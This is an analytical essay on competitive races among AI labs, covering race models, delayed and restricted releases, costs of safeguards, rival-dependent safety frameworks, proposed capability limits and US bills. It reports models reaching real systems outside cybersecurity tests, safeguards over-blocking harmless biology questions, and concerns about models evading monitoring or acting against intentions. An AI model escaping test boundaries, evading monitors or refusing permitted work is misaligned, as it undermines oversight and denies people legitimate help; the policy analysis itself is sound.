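*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which people may find out that a team has been careless and stop using its products. Otherwise, teams share the market in proportion to their speed. If a careless team works 1.5 times as fast as its one careful rival, it gets 60% of the market instead of 50%. If we ignore the prize for finishing first, carelessness lowers a team's expected share once the chance of exposure is above one in six. So a lab's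 incentives depend heavily on whether outsiders can see what it does, and at present they mostly can't.

Theorists disagree about whether a large enough danger would stop the race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms both sides whoever causes it, so the danger doesn't affect whether going first is better than coming second, and both sides race however bad the catastrophe might be. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. I put little weight on either result alone, because small changes in assumptions seem to reverse it.

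### What labs have held back

Labs were delaying models before ChatGPT existed. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent months testing it and teaching it to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it in March 2023. The delay probably did little harm to OpenAI's business, because it launched ChatGPT with an older model in the meantime and no rival was selling anything better.

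Anthropic may have lost more by delaying Claude. It trained the first version in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. It began to offer Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. ChatGPT was famous by then. The effect of a delay is usually hard to measure, and nobody can know whether Claude would have become famous first if Anthropic had released it sooner.

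The clearest recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has restricted to a limited group since early April 2026. The model's successor, Mythos 5, can crack software that people had believed secure, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A limited release can give the maintainers of such software time to repair it before attackers get a similar model. That benefit shrinks if a rival soon sells everyone a model with the same ability.

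Anthropic then began offering one underlying model in two forms. OODA Loop's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners, while Fable 5, which has safeguards, went on general sale. Anthropic did the same with version 5.2 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 passes many questions about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models, but security teams and life scientists can apply for fuller access.

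Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives some idea of what customers lose. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos scored 75.3%, a difference most scientists would hardly notice. For cybersecurity and protein design, the page lists scores only for Mythos. Anthropic has also had to adjust Fable 5's biology safeguards because they blocked too many harmless questions. By default it keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to check for misuse, though it has exempted some business customers while it builds an alternative.

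Anthropic must have lost some sales through these restrictions, but it has published no figure. It could estimate the loss by comparing how much customers spent after hitting a safeguard with how much similar customers spent who never hit one. The split is good evidence that a lab will sell a weaker product than it could, but without such an estimate it is hard to judge how much revenue a lab will give up.

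OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it too gives no number. The pause covered training and internal use of its most capable models, while ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan two weeks before the pause. Stopping training may have freed machines for paying customers, in which case OpenAI gave up research time but relatively little immediate income.

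Anthropic also had accidents. It reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three in which its models had reached real systems outside the test. Beijing Business Today (北京商报) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training. If each engineer costs $1 million a year, the reassignment costs about $150 million a year, plus the value of the features they would have built.

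### Whether caution wins business

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that safety can be good for business. In his account, a "race to the top" works largely through hiring. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practices. He adds that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

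The hiring argument is plausible, because labs depend heavily on a few hundred researchers, many of whom care about safety. But Amodei is describing his own company's success, and the evidence is anecdotal. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, has had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to go public. This shows that a lab can restrict its models and still prosper, but not that the restrictions helped, since customers may just want the best programming model.

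The platform cases suggest that competition will probably give labs enough reason to provide safety that benefits their customers directly, but too little to provide safety that protects everyone equally. Facebook's users came back when it removed alerts that annoyed them. Businesses should likewise be willing to pay for an agent that doesn't delete their files or leak their data. They have much less reason to pay for a safeguard against biological weapons, which protects them whether or not they buy Claude.

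### Promises that depend on rivals

Some labs have written this problem into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

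Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready. The revision separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and made any delay depend on both the size of the danger and whether Anthropic was in the lead. Anthropic's policy therefore also depends on how close its rivals are, while OpenAI's clause responds to what a rival has already released.

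Armstrong and colleagues' model helps explain both. If only the winner's precautions matter, a lab that stays strict and loses the race protects nobody. And the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is roughly what Anthropic acknowledged in its revision.

But these clauses also make it easier for precautions to erode. Each lab decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and the pressure to decide they aren't will be greatest when it is losing customers. If it relaxes its precautions, the next lab can use that to justify relaxing its own. A lab that promises to be safer than its least careful rival can also lower its standards whenever that rival does. OpenAI's requirement to announce an adjustment is valuable because it at least lets others see the erosion. Meta's internal limits on what a protection could cost had no such requirement, and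 outsiders learned of them only through leaks.

A lab may keep a safeguard against cyberattacks longer than OpenAI kept GPT-5's cooler manner, because a failure of the safeguard could lead to lawsuits and new laws. But very few people would notice if a lab shortened a safety test, whereas millions noticed when ChatGPT's tone changed.

### Proposals for a shared limit

By autumn 2026 the leading labs were asking for rules that would bind their rivals too. In September, Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on how fast they improve their models. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordination would let labs take this time without losing their commercial advantage. He warned that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded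 favourably.

In its own proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI calls for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Labs would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious labs will fall behind. But as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI didn't propose a level for the first limit, anyone to check compliance or any penalty for breaking the rules.

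It did suggest a measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing evenly among eight. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores, although he acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of its position. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed perplexity as one of several measures and thanked OpenAI for accepting that disadvantage.

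Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published its equivalent figures and offered to collaborate, but objected to relying on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same perplexity but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on perplexity would have stopped the less capable model first. These figures appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

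Kaplan also thinks that labs could make their perplexity look worse without making their models weaker, and so stay under a limit while giving up almost nothing. A limit on the first stage of training would also encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. YouTube had a similar problem when it rewarded clicks, and again when it rewarded watch time. Kaplan would also measure a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the danger but harder to measure, so labs would have more room to argue about the results.

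Openness, such as publishing scores, is probably helpful if it leads to an agreement that outsiders can check, but it may be harmful if it only tells each lab how close the others are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing about rivals can make a race more dangerous, but the teams can't make agreements, and they also note that secrecy gets in the way of trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace.

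Each proposal also suits the company making it. OpenAI, which was behind Anthropic in Karpf's account, proposed limits on the level of capability, so labs that are behind could catch up while the leader waits. Amodei's November essay includes limits on the speed of improvement, which tend to keep the leader ahead. Both companies may be sincere, but Karpf has good reason to ask whether the industry should write its own rules.

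Congress could set safety rules for AI labs. As of 4 December 2026, its members had introduced three major proposals, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so labs could still compete by taking fewer precautions until the government stepped in. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab released an advanced model, so every lab releasing one would face some delay.

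The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, deals most directly with harm to strangers. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have a clearer claim. It would also put government evaluators inside the labs and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and in September Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet.
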